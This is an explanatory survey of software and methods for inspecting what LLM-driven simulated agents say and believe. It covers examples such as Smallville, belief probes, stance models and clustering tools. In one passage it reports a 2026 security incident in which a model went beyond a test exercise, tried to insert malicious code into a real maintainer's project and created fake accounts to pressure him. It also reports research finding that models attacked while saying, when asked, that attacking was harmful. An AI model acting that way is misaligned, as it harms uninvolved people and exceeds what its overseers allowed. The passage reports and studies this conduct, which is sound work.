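# Tools for inspecting what simulated AI agents believe and say

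## Simulated agents, their records and the tools for reading them

A simulated agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to which a researcher has given a role, a memory and a setting. The researcher then runs it over many steps, usually among other such agents. People build groups of these agents to test things that are costly or risky to try on the public, such as a change to a social network's feed or a new rule for an online community. Social scientists have simulated societies since the early 1970s, but the agents in those older models followed a few hand-written rules, and the models produced mostly numbers. Language-model agents hold conversations, record memories, make plans and give reasons, all in prose. A single run (one complete execution of a simulation) can produce more text than its makers will ever read, so the analyst, meaning whoever inspects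 that output, needs software to get through it.

The software can only show what the agents did. So far there is little evidence on whether people would do the same. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to reproduce human social behaviour. Roughly half compared the agents with something objective, such as real social media data. But 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, in which a rater, sometimes another language model, found the behaviour believable, or the researchers argued that it resembled a familiar social pattern. Most of the studies relied on a single run of the simulation, even though a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

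Agents differ from people in some systematic ways. Larooij and Törnberg point out that model-written conversation tends to be longer and more polite than human conversation. Models are also trained on social science literature, so a pattern that seems to arise from the agents' interactions may be a published finding that the model learned in training. 虎嗅网's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese news article on agent societies, cites a review of 576 simulations in which the model could guess what the researchers were studying about 65 per cent of the time. Some of the group behaviour vanished or reversed on a rerun. Larooij and Törnberg want validation to address the mechanism that a simulation is supposed to explain. Inspection is still useful for finding out what that mechanism was in a given run, although even a perfect trace of a rumour only shows how it spread among programs.

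### One step in a town of 25

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built the example from which much of the field still starts: Smallville, a cartoon town whose 25 inhabitants all ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT. Each inhabitant began as one paragraph of description, which the program cut at the semicolons into a first set of memories. John Lin keeps the pharmacy, loves his family and has a son, Eddy, who studies music theory. (Verbs like "loves" and "decides" are shorthand, as Park and colleagues say themselves. The program retrieves text and generates more text.)

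In one scene from the paper, it is 4:56 pm on 13 February, game time. John has come home early, and Eddy is taking a short walk in the garden.

The step starts with perception, when the game server sends John's program a description of everything within a fixed visual range. The program saves each item as a sentence in John's memory stream, a running list that stores when each entry was created and last used. One new entry records that John saw Eddy walking.

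Then comes retrieval. The stream is too long to hand to the model whole, so the program scores every entry against the present situation and passes on only the best. The score is a plain sum:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program rescales each term to run from 0 to 1. The raw recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory, so after a day it is still about 89 per cent of its original value. The model rates each memory's importance from 1 to 10 when the program creates it; cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close a memory is in meaning to the current situation, which the program calculates by turning both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. In John's case, the search brings up that Eddy is composing a piece for class and likes to walk while he thinks about music.

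The program now gives the model the time, John's status, the observation and these memories, and asks whether John should react. The model answers that he could ask about the composition. Planning and reflection happen less often. The model plans each day in five to eight chunks, then splits those into hours and then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a day, the program asks the model for "reflections", general conclusions about the agent's recent experience with pointers to the entries that support them. The program stores plans and reflections in the same stream, where later searches can find them like any other memory.

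Finally the agent speaks or acts. Another prompt produces John's opening line. This is an utterance, meaning something an agent says to another agent or posts where others can read it. Eddy's program receives the line as an event, searches Eddy's memories and writes a reply, and the two take turns until one ends the conversation. When nobody is talking, the model writes a sentence about what the agent is doing and the server moves the agent's figure on the map.

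### From 25 agents to a billion

Simulations have since grown much larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes AgentSociety, a simulated city with over 10,000 agents, and the imitations of X and Reddit in *OASIS*, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed for up to a million. Guan, He and colleagues (2025) exceeded a billion in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*. In November 2026 the company RenLab AI announced a simulated society of 8.3 billion agents, about one for every living person, according to 钛媒体's *境瞳智能发布83亿Agent模拟社会*, a short notice without technical detail.

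These agent counts are a poor guide to how much text there is to read, because a few dozen agents that write often may well produce more than a much larger population that rarely does. In OASIS, many agents are idle at any moment, and some actions involve no call to a language model. For their billion-agent runs, Guan and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the language model's answers and used it in place of most calls. Agents handled by the small network leave only a label (agree, neutral or disagree). In *IntervenSim*, by contrast, Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2026) used one agent to represent a whole crowd and recorded its state and memory in plain language.

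A talkative run leaves several kinds of record:

- utterances, in conversations or as public posts;
- reasoning text, such as plans, reflections and the reasons a model writes before it picks an action;
- memory entries, with their times;
- prompts, the exact text that went into the model, including whichever memories the search selected;
- actions, from walking to the café to buying, liking or following.

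In chronological order, these make up the run's transcript. Larooij and Törnberg consider a modest run of 100 agents, each with 10 interactions per step, over 100 steps. That takes 100,000 calls to the model. If each call takes in 100 tokens and produces 100 (a token is a word or a piece of one), the agents write 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words by the usual rule of thumb. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take some 500 hours. The run would have cost five dollars on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. A researcher who wants to vary two settings and repeat each combination ten times needs 1,000 such runs, which would cost $5,000 and take about 250 working years to read. The figure of 100 input tokens is a low guess, since Smallville's prompts, which included summaries and retrieved memories, were much longer.

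The text that agents post publicly can be a very small part of the text they process. 虎嗅网 describes a Californian experiment in which 239 agents acted as assistants to real residents. They were not simulated people, but their records have the same structure. In four weeks they processed 17.5 billion tokens and left 469 posts on their forum, or roughly 37 million tokens per post. Much of that was presumably the same material read repeatedly, but what an agent has read still matters to anyone who wants to explain what it wrote. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulated platform where each agent receives a feed of 40 posts at each of 20 steps, so an agent may have received up to 800 posts by the time it writes its last remark.

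### Logs, spreadsheets and replays

The simplest way to read a run is to open its log, a text file to which the program adds a line for every event. A good log is complete, but John's question to Eddy may be thousands of lines away from the memory that prompted it, with events from 23 other agents in between. The reader also has to know how that program names and orders its events.

A spreadsheet is better for counting. Park and colleagues wanted to know how far two pieces of news had spread in Smallville, so they asked all 25 agents two questions at the end of the simulation and marked each answer yes or no. Those answers fit on one small sheet. Spreadsheets work poorly for conversations because each row holds a single line of talk, and sorting the rows by speaker separates replies from the questions.

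Many projects offer a replay instead. Smallville's shows the town from above, with a few emojis over each agent's head for its current action and the full sentence available on a click. The replay makes it easy to see who is in the café but much harder to see why they are there, and a viewer following John misses whatever Isabella is saying across town. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AgentLens*, an early visual tool for such simulations, object that a replay has the same level of detail for every question and that people end up winding it back and forth to find a cause. Newer interfaces partly address these problems. *EconSimulacra* (2026), a simulated economy, keeps the step-by-step playback and adds views of each agent's memories, stress level and past actions.

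### What an analyst wants to know

Most questions about a run concern who holds which belief, when that changed, who said what to whom, and whether an agent's words match its beliefs. Smallville has examples of nearly all of these. At the start, only Isabella knew about her Valentine's Day party and only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor. Two game days later, 13 agents knew about the party and 8 about the candidacy. Whenever an agent said it knew, Park and colleagues searched its memory stream for the conversation in which it had heard the news, and they found one every time.

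The "no" answers are harder to interpret. Rajiv, a painter, said that he hadn't been following the election closely. He had heard about Sam's candidacy, but the search had failed to bring up the right entry. His memory stream suggests that he knows Sam is running, but his answer suggests otherwise. Tom said he wasn't sure there was a party, yet he remembered what he had to discuss with Isabella at it. What agents said didn't always match what they did, either. Of the seven agents who had an invitation and stayed away, four said they were interested in going but had made no plan to.

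To answer questions about timing, researchers need to follow each agent's path, because totals can hide it. Guan and colleagues found that agents in their opinion simulations nearly always passed through "neutral" when moving between "agree" and "disagree". A chart of how many agents held each view could look the same even if half of them had switched sides directly.

### Overview, filter, linked views, drill-down

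Visual analytics combines computed analysis with interactive displays so that a person can reason about more data than they could read. The computer counts, groups and labels the data, and the person looks at the results, picks something out and requests more detail about it.

An analyst might want to know what the agents in Smallville think of Sam Moore. The tool might open with a grid that has a row for each agent and a column for each hour, shaded wherever that agent talked about the election. This is an overview, a display that summarises the whole collection before anyone opens an item. A filter hides every item that does not meet a condition, such as conversations that never mention Sam. Beside the grid, a diagram shows who has talked to whom. The two are linked views, meaning that a selection in one updates the other, so clicking on Tom's row highlights the agents he discussed Sam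 with. Drill-down means going from a shaded cell to a one-line summary of the conversation, and then to the original words.

In sample conversations printed by Park and colleagues, an agent named Tom tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam and thinks him out of touch with the community. But he tells John that Sam has "been working hard in the community" and has a good chance. John tells a visiting reporter that he, Yuriko and Tom "have all agreed to vote for" Sam. If these samples come from one run, a tool that sorts agents into supporters and opponents could put Tom in either group, depending on which conversation it read. Tom may have changed his mind, or the model may have produced whatever suited the person he was talking to. John may also have been wrong about him. To distinguish these explanations, an analyst needs the times of the conversations and the memories included in each prompt,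 and preferably Tom's answer to a direct question that no other agent can hear.

According to Cao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SocialFiVis*, existing simulation platforms tend to favour totals over the details of individual agents' decisions. Their tool simulates online communities that trade digital collectibles, and it lets users move from the health of the whole community to groups of similar members, and then to the reasons individual agents gave. They also warn of false precision, because a crisp line on a screen looks certain even when a second run of the same simulation would have produced a different one.

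## Recording what agents say and measuring what they believe

In the Smallville simulation, an agent named Tom gave two neighbours different opinions of Sam Moore. To find out which opinion he really holds, an analyst can look at what he said to others, what his program wrote for its own use, how he answers a question outside the conversation, and what the language model computed while writing. These four kinds of evidence often conflict, partly because they measure different things.

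When analyzing a run, it is enough to treat a belief as a position that an agent keeps when asked about it in different ways and that fits what the agent does next. Whether a language model believes anything the way a person does is an open question, and an analyst can mostly leave it open.

### Four kinds of evidence

Utterances are the easiest evidence to collect. They are also the most important for questions about how an idea spread, since other agents can only react to what they can read. They are weaker evidence of belief, because language models tend to agree with whatever is in front of them. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, had 140 agents argue in pairs about the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every part. In some runs the agents argued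 about the claim that the ship stays the same, and in others about the claim that it becomes a different one. Starting from an even spread of opinions, the agents came to agree with whichever claim the researchers had chosen. Someone who read the transcripts of only one version could wrongly conclude that the models have a settled view on the puzzle.

Other agents in the simulation don't read an agent's reasoning text or memory entries, so the agent has less reason to flatter anyone in them. A memory stream also shows what information the agent had. But an agent can store an argument without accepting it, just as Rajiv stored the news of Sam's candidacy without being able to use it. The reasoning text also comes from the same model under the same role instructions, and it may leave out the factor that actually decided the agent's choice.

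A belief probe is a question the analyst asks an agent outside the simulation's conversation. The analyst can ask every agent the same question at the same moment, so the answers are easy to compare. However, an agent may not have had a position before it was asked.

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes as it turns an input into an output. Researchers can train a small classifier to recognise, from those numbers alone, whether the network is processing a text by, say, an older or a younger writer. This can reveal information that doesn't appear in the agent's words. This method requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for their best models. A successful classifier also shows only that the information is in the activations, and the network may not be using it.

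### Questions between appointments

*Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool built around belief probes. The researchers had noticed that ChatGPT, when told it was a pediatric neurologist, adopted the profession's stubbornness about diagnoses as well as its tone, and they wanted to see what would shift that stubbornness.

The test case is a simulated seven-year-old girl who suddenly develops obsessive behaviour, separation anxiety and changed handwriting after an infection. Doctors have disagreed for decades about whether an infection can cause this. The proposed condition is called PANDAS when the trigger is a streptococcus infection, and the broader label PANS allows for other triggers. The simulated specialists also disagree at first. The rheumatologist finds an infectious cause plausible because infections can trigger other inflammatory diseases, while the neurologist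 thinks infections are too common to prove anything.

The run is a series of visits by the girl's parent, each to one specialist. The parent and the specialist are both language-model agents, and their conversation is unscripted. After each visit, the specialist writes a summary in a shared medical record, which later specialists may read. Another agent holds hidden laboratory results and releases one only if a doctor has ordered a test that would reveal it. This division of labour produced at least one lifelike failure, in which nobody had tested for strep and the psychiatrist agent, when asked why, replied that pediatricians do that.

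Each boundary between encounters is a breakpoint, where the tool can pause to question an agent. The prompt describes the agent as reflecting privately and requests its answer on a line beginning "Belief:", which a simple text search can extract. The tool saves the answer in the analyst's file, not in the medical record. A run of 15 encounters takes roughly 180 to 200 calls to the model, and the standard version costs 69 cents.

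Seven controls let the analyst vary the run:

- priming gives agents documents before an encounter;
- exposing shows them the medical record before they engage;
- the lab control inserts or alters test results;
- encounter order changes who sees the child when;
- persona and voice set an agent's style and assertiveness;
- forced reflection rewrites the instructions for the medical record so that the agent has to deal with conflicting evidence;
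- probing changes only the analyst's own question or the format of the answer.

Moore and colleagues also use the tool to rerun an encounter with altered evidence.

They followed the pediatrician through the same case under four conditions:

| Condition | Encounter 1 | Encounter 3 | Encounter 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: choose a stance on an infectious cause | skeptical | skeptical | neutral |
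| Same question, after reading a bulletin | skeptical | neutral | believes |
| List ten diagnoses and name the likeliest | viral pharyngitis | PANS | PANDAS |
| Rank diagnoses, then choose a stance | skeptical | skeptical | believes |

The bulletin was an invented notice that the American Academy of Pediatrics had recognised infection-triggered cases as a research focus. It contained nothing about this child, yet every specialist except the neurologist shifted. Other documents had had little effect, so Moore and colleagues suggest that the agents were responding to the source's authority.

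In the last two conditions, the medical inputs match the baseline and only the probe differs. When Moore and colleagues asked for a list of diagnoses, the cautious pediatrician agent behaved more like a detective, which they call "Sherlock mode". They attribute the change to the word "diagnoses". That explanation seems too simple, because the new prompt also asks for ten candidates and drops the stance labels. The answers are also not on the same scale, since naming PANS at encounter 3 is not quite the same as saying that an infection was responsible. The closest comparison is between the first and last rows, which both end in a stance. They match until late in the run and then differ by one step, from "neutral" to "believes". Chance could account for a difference of that size, because each cell has only one label and the model varies between runs.

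Still, an analyst who asked only the baseline question at encounter 3 would have recorded the doctor as a skeptic, while one who asked only for diagnoses would have recorded that the doctor ranked PANS first. Neither would have misread the agent, because the probe's wording is part of the measurement. A stance is hard to interpret without the question that produced it. Moore and colleagues recommend asking both ways and investigating any disagreement. The Ship of Theseus runs suggest putting a proposition to one copy of the agent and its negation to another as another check.

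The pediatrician's role prompt describes it as cautious about overdiagnosis and adds that the Academy's handbook does not endorse PANDAS as proven, so the "skeptical" at encounter 1 partly reflects the researchers' own text. Moore and colleagues also report that the pediatrician's diagnostic actions changed when they asked for a list, which should not happen if the question is truly off the record. The answers may have entered the agent's own later prompts, or the two runs may have differed by chance. Either way, keeping an answer out of the shared record does not stop it from influencing the agent that gave it if that agent can still read it.

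### Six orders of specialists

In another experiment, Moore and colleagues varied the order in which the child saw the neurologist, the psychiatrist and the rheumatologist. They ran each of the six possible orders three times. Each run had 16 encounters, with pediatrician visits at the start, between the blocks of specialist visits and at the end. After every encounter, they recorded belief in an infectious cause on a scale from 0 to 10.

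Scores ranged from 3 to 8 and mostly rose as the visits went on. Moore and colleagues found a significant increase in the pediatrician's scores after a first block of specialist visits only when the specialist was the rheumatologist. After two blocks, the pediatrician's belief was lower if the rheumatologist was the one specialist the child had not yet seen. Rheumatologists gave higher scores when the child had seen a neurologist first than when the child had seen a psychiatrist first.

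Some of this may be persuasion, but the order of specialists also affects the evidence. The simulator produces a test result when a doctor orders the test, so a pediatrician who comes after the rheumatologist may see different lab results as well as a different opinion. To separate the two effects, the analyst would have to hold the lab results fixed while changing the order.

### Belief as a stored number

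Probing is used to infer a belief that nobody recorded. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for this by having the program itself store and update the agent's belief. For a declared proposition, such as "We should introduce compulsory voting", the program keeps a stance between −1 (opposed) and +1 (in favour).

When a message arrives, a language model breaks it into separate arguments and marks each as for or against. A scoring model rates the strength of each argument from 0 to 1. If the new argument nearly repeats one already in memory on the same side, only the stronger of the two stays active, so an opponent can't win by saying the same thing ten times. The program then recalculates the stance from all active arguments:

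L = sum of p × ln(1 + s × g)

S = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

Here p is +1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, and s is the argument's strength. The weight g is the anchoring weight a for arguments the agent started with and the uptake weight u for later ones. L is the logarithm of the odds, and S is the stance.

Suppose a is 0.7 and an agent starts with two arguments for compulsory voting, of strengths 0.8 and 0.6. Then L is ln(1.56) + ln(1.42), or about 0.80, and the stance is +0.38. Its opponent makes an argument against, of strength 0.9. With u at 0.4, the program subtracts ln(1.36), about 0.31, so L falls to 0.49 and the stance to +0.24. With u at 1.0, the stance would have fallen to +0.08.

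The program turns the new stance, which is a number, into an instruction to the language model about how strongly to argue, and the model writes the reply. The model can't change the number directly. Yang and colleagues checked that the number affects the writing by having another model score the replies without seeing the assigned stances. Its scores correlated with the assigned stances at 0.96.

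This makes it easy to audit why an agent changed its position. If an agent turns against compulsory voting in round nine, the analyst can list the arguments that led to the change, with their weights, and redo the sum. If an argument looks misread, the error is in the extraction step, and the analyst can see where.

The rule reconstructs people's final opinions only slightly better than assuming that nobody changed their mind. Yang and colleagues replayed 2,495 records of human participants who had privately stated their opinions before and after an online discussion. The rule's typical error was 0.466 on the scale from −1 to +1, compared with 0.489 when assuming no change. The gain was much larger for the 542 people who moved in the direction of the arguments they received (0.395 against 0.718), but identifying that group requires already knowing their final opinions.

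The stored number is also a belief only because the researchers call it one. Yang and colleagues state that the stance reflects a rule they chose and imposed, and that how a language model would revise its views without that rule is a separate question. An analyst can therefore know the agent's stance at every step and still know nothing about what the underlying model would have answered.

### Working back from the path

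In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) take the opposite approach and try to infer an agent's underlying position from how its stated opinions change. They arranged three agents in a ring and gave them a set of symptoms and 42 possible diseases. Each agent listed the five diseases it considered most likely, with probabilities. In each of the next five rounds, it saw its own last answer and one neighbour's, then revised its list.

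Older mathematical models of opinion treat such revisions as averaging. Each agent moves part of the way towards its neighbours, or back towards its own starting point, so no opinion can leave the group's initial range. Some of these groups did leave that range. In one run on a COVID case, the probability of the correct answer rose from about 0.60 to 0.93, which was higher than any of the three agents had started.

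Pokharel and Dantu explain this with an anchor, a fixed position that keeps pulling on the agent and that never appears in the conversation:

new opinion = old opinion + α × (neighbour − old) + β × (anchor − old)

If an agent and its neighbour both give COVID a probability of 0.60, the neighbour does not influence the agent. With an anchor at 0.90 and β at 0.34, the agent's opinion still rises by 0.34 × 0.30, to about 0.70. When the anchor is unknown, the researchers use the known old opinions, neighbours' opinions and changes to fit α, β and the product β × anchor by least squares. They then divide the product by β to get the anchor.

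The anchor model has an extra adjustable quantity for every agent, so it will always fit its own data better than the averaging models. Pokharel and Dantu therefore fitted it on two runs of each case and used it to predict the steps of a third. On their measure, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average change. For Llama-3.1-70B, the anchor model scored 0.44, against about 0.05 for the averaging models. It did no better than averaging for Qwen3-32B (0.08 against 0.10) and far worse for gpt-oss-20b (−0.94 against 0.13). They acknowledge that the finding is nearly limited to one language model.

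They also say that calling the anchor an internal belief is an interpretation, since they never looked inside the models. There is at least one simpler explanation, because a model that raises its stated confidence whenever someone asks it to reconsider would produce a similar pattern. The anchor also need not be correct, as Llama's groups reached the right diagnosis least often, in 43 per cent of runs.

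In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) found a related pull in larger networks. They gave each simulated agent an opening stance on a contested topic, had the agents discuss it, and tested which components of the older opinion models best explained how opinions changed. Adding a drift towards one fixed opinion, which depended on the language model and the topic, cut the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88 per cent. So when a simulated population converges, an analyst should check where that model tends to end up on that topic before attributing the convergence to the agents' arguments.

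Their procedure also produces a private and a public version of every opinion. Before each post, the agent reads a few of its neighbours' posts and writes an internal justification of its position. A second prompt then turns the justification into a post. Probine and colleagues calculate opinion from the post alone, by measuring whether it is closer in meaning to a sample text in favour or a sample text against. Someone with the full record could score the justifications too. Agreement between the two scores wouldn't prove much, because the model writes the post from the justification. A mismatch would be more interesting, because it would mean that the opinion changed between the private justification and the public post.

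### A dashboard of the model's internals

Reading a model's activations could in principle settle some of these doubts. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), by Chen, Wu and colleagues, describes TalkTuner, a dashboard beside a chat window that shows such readings to ordinary users. The researchers trained classifiers on the activations of an open Llama 2 chat model to detect its estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The display updates during the conversation, and users can override a reading, for instance by setting their education to "college", to see whether the answers change.

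The override matters more here than the display. If changing the internal value also changes the reply, the network was using that information, or at least can use it. A reading alone can't show this. In a study, the 19 participants liked seeing the readings and felt more in control, and the dashboard helped them notice biased answers. But TalkTuner reads a chatbot's assumptions about its user. Reading Tom's opinion of Sam Moore would require a separate classifier, trained on examples in which somebody already knew what the agent thought, and an analyst doesn't have such examples.

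### Answers and conduct

An agent can act differently from what it says, as some of the party guests in Smallville did. The most careful measurements of this gap come from a security test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model went beyond the exercise and tried to get malicious code accepted into a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test. It also created fake accounts to pressure that person. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

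The model's reasoning described the people it was targeting as "personas" who were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines how much that description had to do with the attack by going back to the moment just before it. On long tasks, a model works from a running summary of what it has done. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the model was on the real internet. From each edited summary, they separately let the model continue its task with simulated tools and asked it directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

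With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but even with all 16 it kept attacking in every sample. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The wording of the question mattered here too. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

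The reasoning text was no more reliable. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. When asked whether the maintainer was real, the models also gave bad arguments, and every argument that Järviniemi and colleagues classed as clearly invalid favoured the view that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 often saw a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent, though a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. They also suggest that its safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult assignments, but they lacked the information about its training to test this.

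One problem with the experiment is that the replays really were simulated, so a model that acted as if nobody could get hurt would have been right. The researchers left one model, GPT-6 Astra, out of this part of the study because it too often suspected a simulation, and they judge that the problem did not significantly affect their analysis of Mythos 5. The experiment also used cybersecurity tasks, so nobody should apply its percentages to a simulated town. An analyst can still use the design there by copying an agent at a chosen moment, asking one copy what it thinks or intends, letting the other continue, and comparing the two.

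### What a log needs for later inspection

Most of the checks in this section are impossible if the program didn't save the right things at the time. A log that supports them has to contain:

- the full prompt for every call to the model, including the role description and any running summary, since a change in either can change the answer;
- the model's complete output, with private reasoning kept apart from utterances and a note of which agents could read each one;
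- the model's version, its randomness settings and the order of messages, which Moore and colleagues use to decide whether a stored response can stand in for a fresh one;
- every belief probe with its full wording, its answer options, its place in the run, the raw reply as well as the label taken from it, and whether the reply entered any later prompt;
- every action and its result, including attempts that failed, so that someone can compare conduct with answers;
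- for agents with a stored stance, the update rule, its settings, all the arguments (including the inactive ones) and the whole path of the number, because different settings can reach the same final stance by different routes;
- an identifier for each item, and pointers from an utterance to the call that produced it and the memories that went into that call.

Activations are too bulky to save for every call. With an open model, saving them is usually unnecessary, because anyone with the same weights and the exact text can recompute them, to a close approximation, by running the text through the network again. With a closed model, only the company that runs it can do this.

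## Summarising and grouping thousands of outputs

Lu and colleagues, who built AgentLens, report that a single agent can generate hundreds of events at one time point. Many of these are duplicates, because the program copies the same text into several prompts or describes the same observation more than once. To produce an overview, a tool has to condense the records into fewer, larger units, which always leaves something out.

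The tools differ mainly in what they group by. AgentLens groups records that are close in time. Others group by theme or purpose, or place similar texts near each other on a map. Tom's remark that he doesn't like Sam Moore might stand out in one of these displays and be almost impossible to find in another.

### Cutting a day into stretches

AgentLens first collects everything logged about one agent at one time point, including its location, actions, new memories and conversation. A language model outside the simulation summarises this as a brief description and a few emojis. Another model then converts the description into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers like those Smallville's program compares to find relevant memories. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Finally, AgentLens finds moments when the embeddings change abruptly and cuts the agent's timeline there.

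The comparison uses cosine similarity, which treats each embedding as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

k(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The answer is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

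To decide where to cut, the program needs to know how mixed a stretch of time is. For a stretch with n embeddings, the cost is

c = n − (1/n) × (sum of k over all n × n pairs)

where the pairs include each embedding with itself. If all the descriptions are the same, every k is 1 and the cost is zero. The more they differ, the higher the cost. The discrepancy d is the amount of cost that a cut would remove:

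d = c(whole stretch) − c(left part) − c(right part)

Suppose an agent sleeps for two time points and then writes for two, and that the embeddings have two numbers each: (1,0), (1,0), (0,1), (0,1). Of the 16 pairs, 8 have a similarity of 1 and 8 have 0, so the whole stretch has a cost of 4 − 8/4 = 2. A cut in the middle leaves two uniform parts, each with a cost of 0, so d = 2 − 0 − 0 = 2. A cut after the first time point leaves one part with a cost of 0 and another with one time point of sleep and two of writing, which has a cost of 3 − 5/3 = 4/3. This gives d = 2 − 0 − 4/3 = 2/3, so the middle is the better place to cut.

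AgentLens slides two adjoining windows along the timeline, calculates d at the boundary between them and cuts where d peaks. Lu and colleagues chose this method partly because it is insensitive to brief fluctuations. If each window holds four time points and the agent switches from sleeping to writing exactly at the boundary, d is 4. If the agent instead writes throughout but does something completely different at one time point, d is only 0.25, wherever that point falls in the two windows. AgentLens is then unlikely to cut there, so it groups the odd moment with the writing.

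Lu and colleagues demonstrate the method on a writer's morning in Smallville, using 4,000 time points from midnight to noon. The program reduced these to five behaviours, including "sleep and plan" and "dedicated writing". When they ran it again on the writing period alone, it found five smaller behaviours, including "gather ideas" and "brainstorm". The embeddings also spiked sharply when the agent formed a memory or noticed an object, and the method treated these spikes as minor parts of whatever the agent was doing.

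That is reasonable for a description of someone's morning, but it is a drawback for an analyst studying beliefs, who may be looking for new memories. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Sam Moore learns about Isabella's party by overhearing her talk to Giorgio in the same room. The summary for that moment accurately describes Sam as writing his novel, but it doesn't mention the party. The user noticed the memory because a keyword search for "party" had highlighted it.

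The labels lose information too. AgentLens labels each segment with the description of its first time point, so an unusual first moment produces a misleading label for the whole segment. The tool also divides each selected timeline into ten segments, regardless of how much happened. When the analyst zooms in, it divides the visible part again, which recovers a lot of detail, but only if the analyst has zoomed in on the right place.

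### Sorting by theme

Timelines do little to help someone who wants to know what all 25 agents said about Sam, since their remarks are scattered across many conversations. In *LLM Comparator*, Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024) describe a way of grouping by theme that they developed at Google for a related problem. Engineers there compare two language models by having a third judge which answered a prompt better, and why. A test can include thousands of prompts, often with several judgements for each, and the engineers want to know which reasons come up most.

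Kahng and colleagues group similar reasons by choosing the cluster names first. A language model reads a sample of the reasons and proposes a varied set of labels, such as "is more concise". The program then compares the embedding of every reason with the embedding of every label, and adds the reason to a label's cluster if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is above a threshold the researchers chose by experiment. A reason can belong to several clusters or none. In the researchers' tests, this was faster and worked better than having an algorithm form the clusters first and then naming them.

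Suppose an analyst used this method in Smallville with the labels "praises Sam", "criticises Sam" and "discusses the party". An agent remarks that Sam works hard but is out of touch, and the remark's similarities to the labels are 0.62, 0.58 and 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the remark joins both clusters about Sam, as it should. At 0.6 it joins only the praise cluster, and at 0.7 it joins none. Because one remark can join two clusters, the cluster sizes needn't add up to the number of remarks, and the analyst shouldn't read them as shares of a total.

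Rare themes may never get a label, because the model proposes labels from a sample. If 5 posts out of 5,000 mention a plot to rig the election and the model is given 200 posts chosen at random, there is about an 82 per cent chance that the sample includes none of the five. Users of LLM Comparator can add a label by hand, but they must first suspect that the theme exists.

Kahng and colleagues warn that the calls to the language model can go wrong, and that embeddings reflect syntax (how a sentence is built) as well as meaning. The influence of syntax is a problem for studying stances. "I will vote for Sam" and "I won't vote for Sam" share a topic and almost all their words, so their embeddings may be closer to each other than either is to "Sam has my full support". Such clusters are therefore more reliable for identifying what agents talk about than which side they are on.

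Some information is lost before the clustering starts. LLM Comparator first summarises the judges' reasons, and if four out of six judgements favour one model, the summary covers only those four. Changing the labels or thresholds afterwards cannot recover the other two. A tool that summarised each Smallville agent's majority opinion this way could easily drop Tom's one criticism of Sam.

### Grouping by purpose

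A tool can also group records by the goal they serve, even if they are hours apart and about different things. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for developers of agent teams that carry out tasks rather than simulate people. The researchers tested it on Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator agent plans the work and assigns steps to agents that browse the web, read files, or write and run code. One developer they interviewed said that a single agent's step may mean little on its own, because a later step can make up for one that failed.

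The tool's three layers come from Activity Theory, a psychological framework for describing what people do. An activity has a broad motive, such as helping a local community through a volunteer event. Actions are the goals within it, such as coordinating the volunteers, and operations are routine steps like sending an email. In DiLLS, the layers hold the following:

- **Activities:** each plan the system tried, why it failed and what changed in the next one, along with the status of every action (completed, failed or not started), the agents that worked on it and the progress they made.
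- **Actions:** the operations that went into one action, each with its type and a short version of its result.
- **Operations:** the detailed log of what an agent did.

The log often lacks information that the upper layers need. For example, it may not record why the orchestrator thought a plan had failed. DiLLS therefore uses structured questions, adapted from prompts that Magentic-One already uses, to have the agent system evaluate how far each action has got, whether the latest operation made progress and how the plan should change. A model then summarises the goals of the operations. The tool joins consecutive operations into one segment, with its own summary, if they all made progress or if none did.

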